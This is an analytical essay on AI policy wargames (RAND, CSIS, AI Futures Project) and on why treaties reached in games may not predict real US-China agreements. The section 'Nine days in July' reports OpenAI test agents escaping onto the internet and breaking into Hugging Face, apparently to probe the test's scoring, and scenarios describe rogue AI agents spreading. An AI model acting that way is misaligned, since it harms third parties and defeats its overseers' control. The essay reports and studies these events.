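If the alarmed president instead faces a Chinese leader who sees no danger, China values the race at 10 points and the president can offer nearly 30. So if the country ahead in the race is alarmed, it can offer an unworried rival enough to win its consent. An alarmed country that is far behind has too little to offer to win consent from the one ahead.

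Whether China can offer the president a better deal than racing depends on the size of the American lead. If a race would split the benefits evenly, an alarmed China could offer an unworried president up to 61 points, more than the 50 the president expects from racing. China's efforts to close the gap in computing power therefore made sense as diplomacy, but nine months was probably too short for them to work.

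A country that is behind can also make racing less attractive to the country in the lead. During Optimal China, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the computing power that remained. By credibly threatening such strikes, China might make racing unattractive enough to the United States to get a deal, but it would also risk starting a war.

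### If this leader, then perhaps this deal

The two games support the claim that a pause might follow if an American president were alarmed and competent enough to lead. Optimal China adds that the same resolve from China's leaders might not be enough. Neither game is evidence of how likely such a president is, because the organisers chose to include one.

A game that assumes an alarmed president doesn't estimate how likely one is, and that probability matters a great deal. Suppose an alarmed president would get a pause 80 per cent of the time. If the chance that such a president is in office when it matters is 10 per cent, the chance of a pause by this route is 8 per cent, but if it is 50 per cent, the chance of a pause rises to 40 per cent. Polls, elections and politicians' records can help estimate how likely such a president is.

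One game cannot establish the 80 per cent either. If only one in five games with an alarmed president ended in a pause, a single game would still have a 20 per cent chance of ending in one. The bargaining argument is the more useful result, because people can examine it without replaying the game. To test it in further games, the organisers could fix the AI's goals, run the same opening several times with each government as the alarmed one, and then start some games a year earlier to give China more time.

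### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the project considers it "plausible enough to aim for".

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, calls the Plan A scenario a wish list. He explains that it has America make only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally. The first of the two games made much the same assumption, so the scenario and the game are not independent evidence that a deal would follow.

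Plan A's authors do not think it is likely. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that their individual estimates range from 3 to 15 per cent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the page for a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it", a broader target. Friedman also reports that they estimate about a 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The figures he reports imply a chance of roughly 2 to 8 per cent that the powers make the deal and keep it working without serious impairment for a decade.

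Friedman accepts that Plan A is a recommendation but does not think it is plausible. He mainly objects that a shared fear does not settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or who gets which benefits. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks these are the concessions Washington would be most likely to reject. In terms of the example above, a president might be willing to give China 25 points but be blocked by Congress.

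Friedman also doubts that the Chinese government would want what the plan offers. He says the authors expect the Communist Party to change its position once it understands what is at stake. But he argues that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international consortium. If he is right, an American offer of 30 points might be worth less to Beijing than the 10 it could get alone, and the alarmed president could not secure its consent just by offering more points.

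The plan also makes large practical demands. It needs declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power in about three years. Friedman notes that the authors' own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track. He also disputes their claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", because Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others would all want something in return.

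The AI Futures Project argues that cheating would not be worth the risk, because a secret project would have to stay hidden and also progress fast enough to win. It puts the chance of this below 10 per cent in the scenario. A reader objected that if the agreement slows America while a secret Chinese project continues, China is better off even if the project never catches up. The estimate does not address this objection, because it concerns only whether the project wins.

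Another reader pointed to an assumption that comes before any bargaining, that by 2028 American politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence, inseparable from the rivalry with China. Even if they do, the reader argued, an alarmed government might take over the AI companies, an option the reader could not find in the plan.

Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps. In the interview, recorded in July 2026 and summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he expected a president to face the decision in 2028 or 2029. He favoured regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, which would let the United States start without waiting for a treaty. But this plan still needs a president who wants to start, and slowing American companies first would give up some of the lead that made China willing to deal.

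## Why do crises arrive so quickly in AI exercises?

"Optimal China" gave China about nine months to bargain. Other exercises set a much closer deadline, and some begin after the disaster has already happened. This matters for rapid treaties because people usually expect the fear caused by a crisis to make the rivals agree. A crisis that the organisers wrote into the scenario is no evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but one that the players caused is at least weak evidence of how rivals might stumble into one.

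### Crises that the organisers write

RAND has run hundreds of two-hour tabletop exercises on AGI in a series called Infinite Potential. A typical session opens just after a shock. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario with 50 players in total.

The players act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert tells the players that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what the president should do. The story then jumps forward a week, and they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around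 the world and are taking over factories. The players advise the president again and look back at their first answers.

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials. Eleven of them were in the same session, so the other three sessions consisted mostly of analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Other scenarios in the series also begin with a shock and then add a new problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about unrest in the United States. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises RAND's report on six sessions of a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

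| Scenario | Runs | Opening shock | What the organisers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A deadly cyberattack of unknown origin | Uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year | An American company claims to have AGI and asks for government support |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A new Chinese AI system closes the gaps that gave the United States access to Chinese networks | Cyberattacks hit American industry, banks and telecoms, and disrupt Taiwan |
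| Societal Warfare | 7 | A Chinese influence campaign exploits American anger about AI | Attackers physically strike AI infrastructure |

Another RAND report covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. They used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and one each on business and civil society, European energy, and energy on the Korean Peninsula. Some of the Cyber Surprise sessions may appear in both reports, so adding up the published counts could count them twice. Loss of control over AI is only part of the subject, because RAND wanted to know what governments and companies would need if public trust, the economy and control of the technology were all at risk of failing. In every scenario, AGI has already outpaced the institutions meant to govern it before the players make any decisions.

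Every scenario in the series is supposed to contain an acute crisis, so the number of crises in these games is not evidence of how often to expect one. RAND designed them this way, Smith and colleagues explain, because they think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance rather than in response to particular incidents. That may well be right, but the exercises cannot test it because they are built on that assumption.

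### Whom the players blame

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

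They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

Players in Cyber Surprise were strikingly willing to escalate, according to Faster, Please! Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use what access the United States still had to Chinese networks, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They had good reason to, because American access was disappearing as the Chinese system repaired one weakness after another. If the organisers had left that access in place, the players would have had much less reason to hurry. The later cyberattacks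 could have come from the Chinese government, an AI that its operators no longer controlled, or someone else exploiting the confusion, and the players never established which.

A fast crisis does not always produce fast decisions. The Societal Warfare players, who included former federal officials, law students and academics, struggled to work out who was responsible and agree on a response in time to be useful. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. The players also thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate.

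The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about which danger was greater. Some worried more about falling behind China and wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Others worried more about safety and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China, a friendly understanding short of an alliance. This is the clearest call in the series for the kind of bargain that might lead to a treaty, and it came from players who already took the risks to humanity seriously.

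Whether players want to work with Beijing therefore depends partly on what the organisers tell them. The Robot Insurgency players had a reason to cooperate once they learned of a common enemy in the second briefing. The Societal Warfare players faced a hostile China, and RAND's recommendations from those games include export controls and closer work with allies, but no talks with Beijing. A count of the games in which players called for talks with China would depend heavily on how many scenarios had a rogue AI as the culprit.

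None of these four scenarios could have produced a treaty, because all the players were advising the American president and nobody played China. They could only recommend that the president seek an agreement. The lack of treaties in these games is therefore no evidence that treaties are hard to reach. A recommendation to cooperate is also weak evidence that they are easy, since nobody on the other side could refuse. The cooperation the Robot Insurgency players had in mind was also narrower than a treaty on AI development, since two governments could block the same malicious traffic for a month without agreeing to limit the systems they build.

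### A House exercise with a machine playing Beijing

Members of the US House of Representatives took part in an exercise in July 2026 that did have an opponent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran it for members of the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), participants included Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, all Republicans, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. They played Washington, and according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent of the same name played Beijing. The agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

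The organisers had still written the crisis in advance. In their scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China holds a huge military exercise that effectively cuts off Taiwan, and American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need. In each of the game's three moves, both sides divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens on it than its opponent.

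In the first move, the Americans spread out their defences, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. In the second, it attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT services that connect shippers, terminals and government customers. In the third, it targeted AI logistics software that the Americans had left undefended and tried to corrupt the data people use to make decisions.

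This scoring system helps an attacker that concentrates its forces. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the Americans put two on every target. Red Kraken can put five on each of four targets and win all four. If the Americans instead put five tokens on each of four targets, they leave the other six undefended, and Red Kraken can win all six with 18 tokens. So the quick series of successful attacks came partly from the rules.

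The agent Red Kraken made moves that resembled past Chinese operations, unsurprisingly, because its makers trained it on them. Its larger choices can't be checked, because nobody knows what China's leaders would do in a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. CSIS nonetheless believes the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing.

The lawmakers had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. But the two sides could use their tokens only to attack and defend, and CSIS describes no point at which either could offer terms. An AI agent could be built to negotiate, though language models that play governments may tend to escalate themselves.

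McCaul concluded from the exercise that it was time "to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). The game could not show whether such a lead would help, because it tested how to defend transport networks against one opponent of fixed ability. To find out, CSIS could have run the same crisis several times with different gaps between American and Chinese AI. McCaul had told the players before they began that China was only three to five months behind, so the exercise may have strengthened a view he already held.

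### Crises that the players create

Other games begin in relative calm, and the players cause the crisis. In Intelligence Rising, for example, runners-up attacked the team that was about to win. Such crises could develop over years in the story and then play out in minutes at the table, as the collapse of the Singapore Agreement did.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) starts from the possibility that the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry, to secure its own lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The attack could be a cyber operation or a military strike. RAND wants to know when a competitor would resort to this and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. It has designed a game called Breakwater to study such attacks.

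It is also studying how players' beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take. These beliefs could explain much of why crises arrive so quickly. A government that expects its rival to reach AGI in ten years has time to catch up, negotiate or wait for better intelligence. If it expects AGI in six months, and believes the winner will dominate permanently, an attack this month may look safer than waiting. Two governments with the same number of chips and researchers could therefore act differently because their forecasts differ. So an organiser can bring on a crisis without any inject, by telling the players that AGI is close.

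RAND describes its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they are not yet estimates of how often rivals attack. The subject of the game may also affect the players, because people who know the game is about preventive attack may be more willing to try one. The researchers could learn more by giving similar groups the same starting position and changing only the date when the players expect AGI. If attacks were much more common when that date was closer, that would support the idea that short timelines are dangerous in themselves.

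*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier RAND game in which national leaders have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while also dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. This is closer to a real government's situation than a meeting about a single emergency, because the leaders have to choose which problem to deal with first. RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how to design games as well as about how nations might behave. The two are hard to separate, since the designer decides how many problems compete for the players' attention and how quickly they get worse.

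### Where the speed comes from

A two-hour session with two turns leaves the players less than an hour for each, including the briefing. Robot Insurgency covers the week between its turns in one sentence, so the players experience the attack and the discovery of its source in the same session. They cannot use that week to examine the malicious code, telephone Beijing or reconsider their decisions. A real government could do these things, and might learn enough to avoid a bad decision.

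Organisers can add to the pressure with injects, which are events introduced during play. RAND delivers most of its news in two large briefings, but an organiser can also introduce an event every few minutes, so that players have to respond to each one before they have finished with the last. Real crises also have quiet periods and reports that turn out to be wrong, but organisers have little reason to include many of either in a short session.

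Most of the bureaucracy is also missing. When the RAND players sit down, an imaginary staff has already prepared their options, an expert is ready to answer questions, and every department head is in the room. The players represent the interests of their positions only loosely. A player acting as the Treasury secretary doesn't have to ask the Treasury's lawyers whether an order is legal, or wait while another department objects. Some players in Two Moonshots noticed this. They favoured an aggressive response because they thought the first country to reach AGI would have a large advantage, and Predd and colleagues point out that carrying it out would mean bypassing the government's normal processes.

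An official also has to decide that there is a crisis before anyone calls a meeting about it. In Robot Insurgency, the National Security Advisor has already decided this. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe this decision as one of the main difficulties in their exercises. They ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. Criminals were using a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a more routine problem. They wanted governments to agree in advance on when such a problem becomes a national crisis.

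These sessions used the same two-turn method as RAND's American exercises, so the short format does not always stop players from considering whether there is an emergency. The opening briefing also matters. A report of twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles leaves much less room for doubt than a rising number of thefts and intrusions.

The European officials also thought international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, which people might not expect from an exercise that makes diplomacy look easy. However, the officials were all playing members of their own cabinets, so they were probably drawing on their experience of real negotiations rather than on play between opposing teams.

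Finally, an exercise needs a story that gives people something to discuss. If the first turn's cyberattack turned out to be a minor fault that an engineer fixed overnight, participants would have little to talk about in the second hour. Smith and colleagues say the second turn usually makes the crisis worse, and that they made small changes between runs of Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion. These choices are sensible for a planning exercise, but they probably make the crises faster and more serious than a random selection of real incidents.

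RAND could check how much this matters by giving some groups a second turn in which they learn that the attack was an accident and the damage has stopped. Players who had recommended moving forces towards Taiwan would have to decide whether to call those forces back. This would also show whether a rushed decision is easy to reverse. The present version cannot show that because the news always gets worse.

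### Nine days in July

A real incident allows a rough comparison. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents found a way onto the internet. According to CSIS, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to achieve the test's goal. The main dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from Fortune's reporting.

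| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | 11 July | 0 |
| The attack ends | 13 July | 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 26 August | 46 |

It took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its source, or seven from the end. Robot Insurgency, which RAND wrote more than a year earlier, allows one week for the same discovery. So the scenario was not unrealistically fast on this point.

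But this is only one case, and it was easier than the imaginary one because the company that identified the agents was also running them. It could presumably compare the attack with its own records. An American agency trying to trace agents that belonged to a Chinese company, or to nobody, would have no such records and might never be sure. The real agents also did less damage, since they broke into a company, while the imaginary ones attacked machinery around the world and killed people.

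Understanding why the agents did it took longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026, more than six weeks after the attack began. It concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring system worked. The players in Robot Insurgency also wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve, but had to advise the president without an answer. A government in a real crisis might have to do the same.

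The four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery are the part that most resembles the first turn of Robot Insurgency. If the attack had shut down a power grid, the president's advisers would have spent those days deciding whether to prepare for conflict with China or ask it for help. Players in the exercise have less than an hour to make that choice. This is useful practice, but four days would give the advisers time to discover that their first suspicion was wrong.

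The incident is therefore better evidence that a crisis can arrive quickly than that governments can reach an agreement quickly. None of these dates marks a diplomatic step. Governments could begin negotiating a treaty once they knew what had happened, but they would still have to agree on what to limit and how to verify the limits.

### What a short session is good for

RAND has good reasons for making its crises sudden. Smith and colleagues explain that a two-hour session requires no preparation, so RAND can run it many times and hear from people with very different backgrounds. RAND uses the sessions to find out what information, equipment and plans a government would lack. A sudden crisis reveals these gaps well because the players have to use whatever already exists.

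In Robot Insurgency, for example, the players wanted to shut down the dangerous machines without shutting down everything else. They doubted that the government knew which machines were most at risk or could coordinate with the companies that made them. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. They also noted that most people with the skills to analyse a rogue AI work for private companies. These gaps would remain if the crisis took a month instead of a week, so the findings do not depend much on the scenario's pace.

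An exercise can reveal a diplomatic gap in the same way. In an earlier war game about Taiwan, members of Congress were repeatedly frustrated that the American and Chinese leaders had no direct and immediate way to talk. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Becca Wasser, a researcher who had played a Chinese official, said in the discussion afterwards that the two countries should have such lines of communication in peacetime. The players had found one reason a real negotiation might start late, which is more useful to a treaty planner than another treaty signed in a game.

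Some real crises also arrive with little warning. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. These cases support RAND's decision to rehearse for sudden events. But in each case a president changed priorities, which one government can do by itself. A treaty requires a rival government to change its priorities too, and then to accept the same text.

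The European officials responded to this problem by calling for international arrangements, prepared in advance, that governments could activate quickly. They did not expect to negotiate new ones in the middle of a crisis. If they are right, how quickly a treaty follows an AI disaster will depend a great deal on how much the two sides have already drafted.

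## Why might it be easier to agree in a game than between states?

The European officials expected real negotiations to be slow, yet players can reach a deal with a rival team in twenty minutes. This is partly because governments must satisfy legislatures, armed forces and voters, which players usually don't have to do. Other differences make agreement harder in a game. Players lack diplomats and draft texts, and the rules may let only one team win.

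The best evidence is a laboratory experiment in which time pressure led to more agreements among people who bargained only for themselves, but more deadlocks among people who bargained for others. Players in an exercise and a president in a crisis both face deadlines, but the players usually answer to nobody, while the president answers to a great many people.

### Worried players and frightening briefings

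Many people who play AI games already worry about AI. Nearly all the Intelligence Rising games included players who worked in the field or were training to. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's account of a session in Berkeley with about 40 players, predicts that many players of a future version will come from AI safety too. Such players may accept a slowdown more readily than a government would, because they think a race is more dangerous.

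Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when a country would rather race than hold back. In their model, published by RAND, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The model has four variables:

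- *A* is the benefit to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the benefit to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first while its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates, for example through misuse of AGI, loss of control over it or a war between great powers.

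A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. On average this gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also costs it c. Racing is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Both countries then race, and both do worse than if they had both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A briefing can change the result by changing c, the players' estimate of the shared danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 20, and that a country holding back against a racing rival has a 25 per cent chance of coming first. Before counting the danger, a country then gains 0.25 × 80 = 20 points by accelerating alone. The players first estimate the danger at 10 points, then raise their estimate to 30 after an expert briefs both teams on how they could lose control of AGI.

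| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected points if c = 10 | Expected points if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

Before the briefing, accelerating earns more whatever the rival does, so both teams race and expect 50 points each. After it, a team that expects its rival to hold back earns 60 points instead of 50 by holding back too. The same players can now cooperate, although the prize and their chances of winning it haven't changed.

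Cooperation is still not certain, because a team that expects its rival to race does better by racing (30 points) than by holding back (10 points). With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a team thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. If the briefing had raised the danger to 100 points, a likelihood above one in five would be enough.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger, which they list as a limitation of the model. In a game, the assumption is nearly true because both teams get the same briefing. Real governments rely on their own experts and may suspect that the other side's warnings are a trick. If one government puts the danger at 30 points and the other at 10, the less worried one races whatever happens, so the more worried one does better by racing too. The alarmed Chinese government in the AI Futures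 Project's game was in a similar position.

Players' fear makes a game overstate the chance of agreement only if real leaders would be less afraid. After a disaster that killed thousands of people, a president might be more afraid than any player.

Climate games provide some evidence that a briefing can change what players agree to. John Sterman of MIT and his team ran World Climate, a role-play of UN climate negotiations, in Paris during the 2015 UN conference. The MIT Energy Initiative reported that the first round's pledges were very close to the real governments' initial pledges. They led to about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, and the team draped a cloth over the players to show how much of the world the sea would cover. The players then negotiated again and limited warming to about 2 °C. Sterman told MIT News that seeing how much their countries would suffer had motivated them. Players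 in another session were no more generous at first, booing one another's offers and finishing the first round at 3.6 °C, according to MIT Technology Review's *Getting to 2°*.

But the real negotiators in Paris could also read projections of the damage, and their initial pledges still fell far short. World Climate gives its players a temperature target, so they learned from the projection both that their countries were in danger and that they had failed at their task. Sterman could separate the two effects by showing some groups the damage without giving them a target.

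### Nobody to answer to

In many games, one person can commit a whole country without consulting anyone. King and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Legislators as Negotiators*, compare politicians with lawyers and business executives, who usually negotiate one deal in private for a single client or employer with clear wishes. Politicians often negotiate while interest groups and the media watch. A player acting as China's leader is in much the same position as the lawyer, except that the player's client is imaginary and doesn't object.

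Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, had some participants negotiate for themselves and others on behalf of constituents, under either high or low time pressure. High time pressure made participants who negotiated for themselves less competitive and more likely to reach agreement, but it made those who represented constituents more competitive and more likely to deadlock.

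A likely explanation is that people bargaining for themselves mainly fear ending up without a deal, while representatives also fear being blamed for giving in. If leaders react as representatives do, the pressure that produces a quick deal in a game could prevent one between states.

The experiment does not show how large the difference between accountable and unaccountable negotiators would be in an AI crisis, where the payoffs may be different. It used the payoffs of a game of chicken. The worst outcome for both sides in that game is that neither yields, so a player who is sure that the opponent will not yield does best by yielding. In the RAND model, a country that is sure its rival will race does best by racing too, and Abraham and colleagues consider the conditions for a game of chicken generally unrealistic for AGI.

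*How Do Politicians Bargain* notes that controlled evidence on how legislators bargain is scarce. It describes an experiment in which 1,100 sitting politicians in five countries played an ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide something and the other can only accept or refuse. Treaty negotiators, by contrast, exchange many offers and often have to persuade others to approve the one they accept.

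Voters do not always make leaders tougher. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a mathematical model of leaders who negotiate international agreements and then face an election. When voters look ahead instead of judging a leader's past record, elections can make it harder for leaders to get better deals for their public, and hawks agree to more conciliatory terms than doves. The model's election is idealised, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding a Senate or an electorate to a game would only make deals rarer.

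Negotiators can agree on a treaty that then fails for lack of approval at home. *World Climate* (Sterman, Franck and colleagues, 2015) says that many countries could not ratify or implement a binding climate treaty because public support for cutting emissions was too weak. Players in a World Climate session can reach agreement without having to win that support.

Organisers can give players someone to answer to. *Can loyal party members be flexible negotiators* (2022) reports experiments on simulated negotiations in the US Congress, in which some players represented districts with consistent views and others represented districts with mixed views. An AI game that split the American team, as Bloomfield favoured, could vary its voters' views in the same way.

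A domestic team also needs something to do. *The Endgame*, D. Scott Phoenix's Berkeley game, had a team of three called "The Public". For two rounds, its players did little except complain and worry. They then attempted a coup against the US government, and the game ended with the outcome unresolved. A vote on each agreement would have given them influence earlier.

Companies can also resist a deal between governments, as Alphabet did in the Singapore game. In the RAND model, governments set the pace of development, so companies are not separate players. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how much harder companies make it to reach a deal.

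### Concessions that cost the player nothing

A player who promises to stop a training run loses nothing outside the game. No investors sell their shares, and no workers lose their jobs. In *The Endgame*, players also gave up little within the story by making such a promise. They declared their moves, such as releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and Phoenix decided what to allow. They had no budget or supply of chips to limit them, so a company lost very little by skipping a release.

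This seems to make agreement easier, but players don't suffer the catastrophe either. Before the briefing, the players in the earlier example could gain 20 points by racing and put the danger at 10. If they care only a tenth as much as a government would about everything in the scenario, the gain shrinks to 2 points and the danger to 1, so they still race. Giving up nothing real makes players more willing to cooperate only if the gain from racing feels less real to them than the danger does.

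Organisers can keep players thinking about the prize by showing a scoreboard every turn, and about the danger by giving a vivid briefing on rogue AI. To test how much such choices matter, they could pay some players according to how well their country does and compare their agreements with those of unpaid players.

### A peace conference replayed by students

The effect of meeting in one room is easier to study when a game copies a real negotiation. Beriker and Druckman (1996), in *Simulating the Lausanne Peace Negotiations, 1922-1923*, recreated part of the conference that ended the conflict between the Allies and the Turkish nationalists after the First World War. Ninety communications students acted as Turkey, Greece, the Soviet Union or the Allies. They had 35 minutes to prepare and 45 to settle four questions about the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, including which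 ships could pass and how large the demilitarized zone should be.

Twenty-two of the 30 groups settled all four questions in time. Negotiations took 27 to 35 minutes on average, depending on which countries took part. The real conference lasted from November 1922 to July 1923, but it also dealt with finance, minorities and the legal status of foreigners. A fairer comparison is with the seven daily rounds on the straits in the transcripts that Beriker and Druckman analysed, and the students were still many times faster than that.

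The organisers made agreement easier by arranging the possible answers to each question between the two sides' opening positions. The students could choose an answer of their own, but they usually only had to agree on which one to circle. The organisers also told them that agreement mattered and described the talks as a unique opportunity for lasting peace. Diplomats have to work out the possible compromises themselves, and their governments may prefer no deal.

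Ninety per cent of the student groups reached the real compromise on merchant ships, 70 per cent agreed on a similar demilitarised zone, and half made a Turk president of the straits commission, as the diplomats had. Only 10 per cent agreed on the real settlement on warships, which let each outside power send a fleet as large as the strongest one on the Black Sea. So a game's outcome can correctly indicate that two sides will reach a deal but differ from the real deal on an important term.

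The real conference also settled all four questions, so the study can't show whether students agree too readily. To test that, researchers would have to replay talks that failed.

In one version of the study's game, Greece and Turkey negotiated alone, without great powers. These players finished fastest, in 27.5 minutes on average, and thought their opponents were friendlier and more trusting than players in the other versions did. Eight of these ten groups settled everything, compared with eight and six in the two versions with coalitions. Trust may therefore have made agreements quicker without making them more common, although ten groups per version are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Having fewer negotiators may also explain some of the speed.

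Trust could matter more in a game with the RAND payoffs. After the briefing in the example, a team needed to think its rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back. A player who had just chatted with the Chinese team during a break might easily believe that, but a president would have to rely on intelligence reports about laboratories no American had visited.

### Terms and inspections that the facilitator supplies

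An agreement in a game can leave out details that would divide the parties. Suppose the American and Chinese teams agree to stop "large" training runs. The Americans mean anything close to the size of today's largest run, while the Chinese mean only runs larger than that. The facilitator announces that the runs have stopped, and nobody discovers the disagreement. In a real negotiation, government lawyers would probably find it before the treaty was signed, and the talks might continue for months or fail.

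The MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative describes a climate simulation in which the players' short memorandum limited warming to 1.9 °C. The players representing China and Russia also pushed for a new international organisation to oversee the agreements, and for a Global Climate Fund with the Agricultural Bank of China as a main investor. To set these up, real governments would have to decide who votes in the organisation, who pays into the fund and who can withhold money from it.

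Vague terms probably make an agreement easier to reach but harder to keep. The gaps in the Singapore Agreement caused trouble within a few turns. Observers miss this kind of trouble if the session stops at the signing or the facilitator never asks what the words mean.

Verification also matters in the RAND model. In every version Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so even countries that would both prefer to hold back need some way to check on each other. In a game, the facilitator can meet this need by announcing that inspections will catch any secret training run. The players can then be sure of something that real states would find very hard to establish.

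A game that guarantees inspections removes one of the main reasons for refusing to sign a treaty. Some organisers avoid this problem, as in Intelligence Rising, where the defection check can expose a poorly verified treaty.

### A wish for a satisfying end

The organisers of World Climate openly steer players towards agreement. Climate Interactive's *World Climate Simulation* describes a two-to-three-hour session whose goal is a global agreement to keep warming well below 2 °C. The group's *World Climate Facilitator Guide* (2018) tells facilitators to allow two or three rounds of negotiation to reach that goal. If the players fall short, the facilitator shows them what success would have taken, and the discussion afterwards covers their feelings, hope and what they could do themselves. The MIT initiative calls a deal in line with the Paris Agreement the "desired outcome" of any game that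 uses the same climate model.

This makes sense for teaching, because people who leave without hope may be less likely to act. But the organisers cannot use the number of successful sessions to estimate how often governments would succeed.

Players often want the talks to succeed, too. In another session described by the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative, they cheered when they agreed on a path to 2 °C at the last second, after three hours of talks. The organisers then said this was only the first round. They gave everyone new roles as countries, said the agreement had leaked to the press, and asked the players to decide whether their countries could support it.

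An AI game could use the same second round. Once the American and Chinese teams had signed, their members could play senators, generals and company directors who had no part in the negotiations, and decide whether to accept the text. Organisers could then count how many agreements were accepted.

A game does not have to end peacefully to be satisfying. The designer who wrote about *The Endgame* also wants players to have a satisfying game, and thinks this requires a way to win. One proposal gives each faction its own victory conditions and makes everyone else lose if the AI wins. This would give players a common enemy, but they could also enjoy sabotaging one another.

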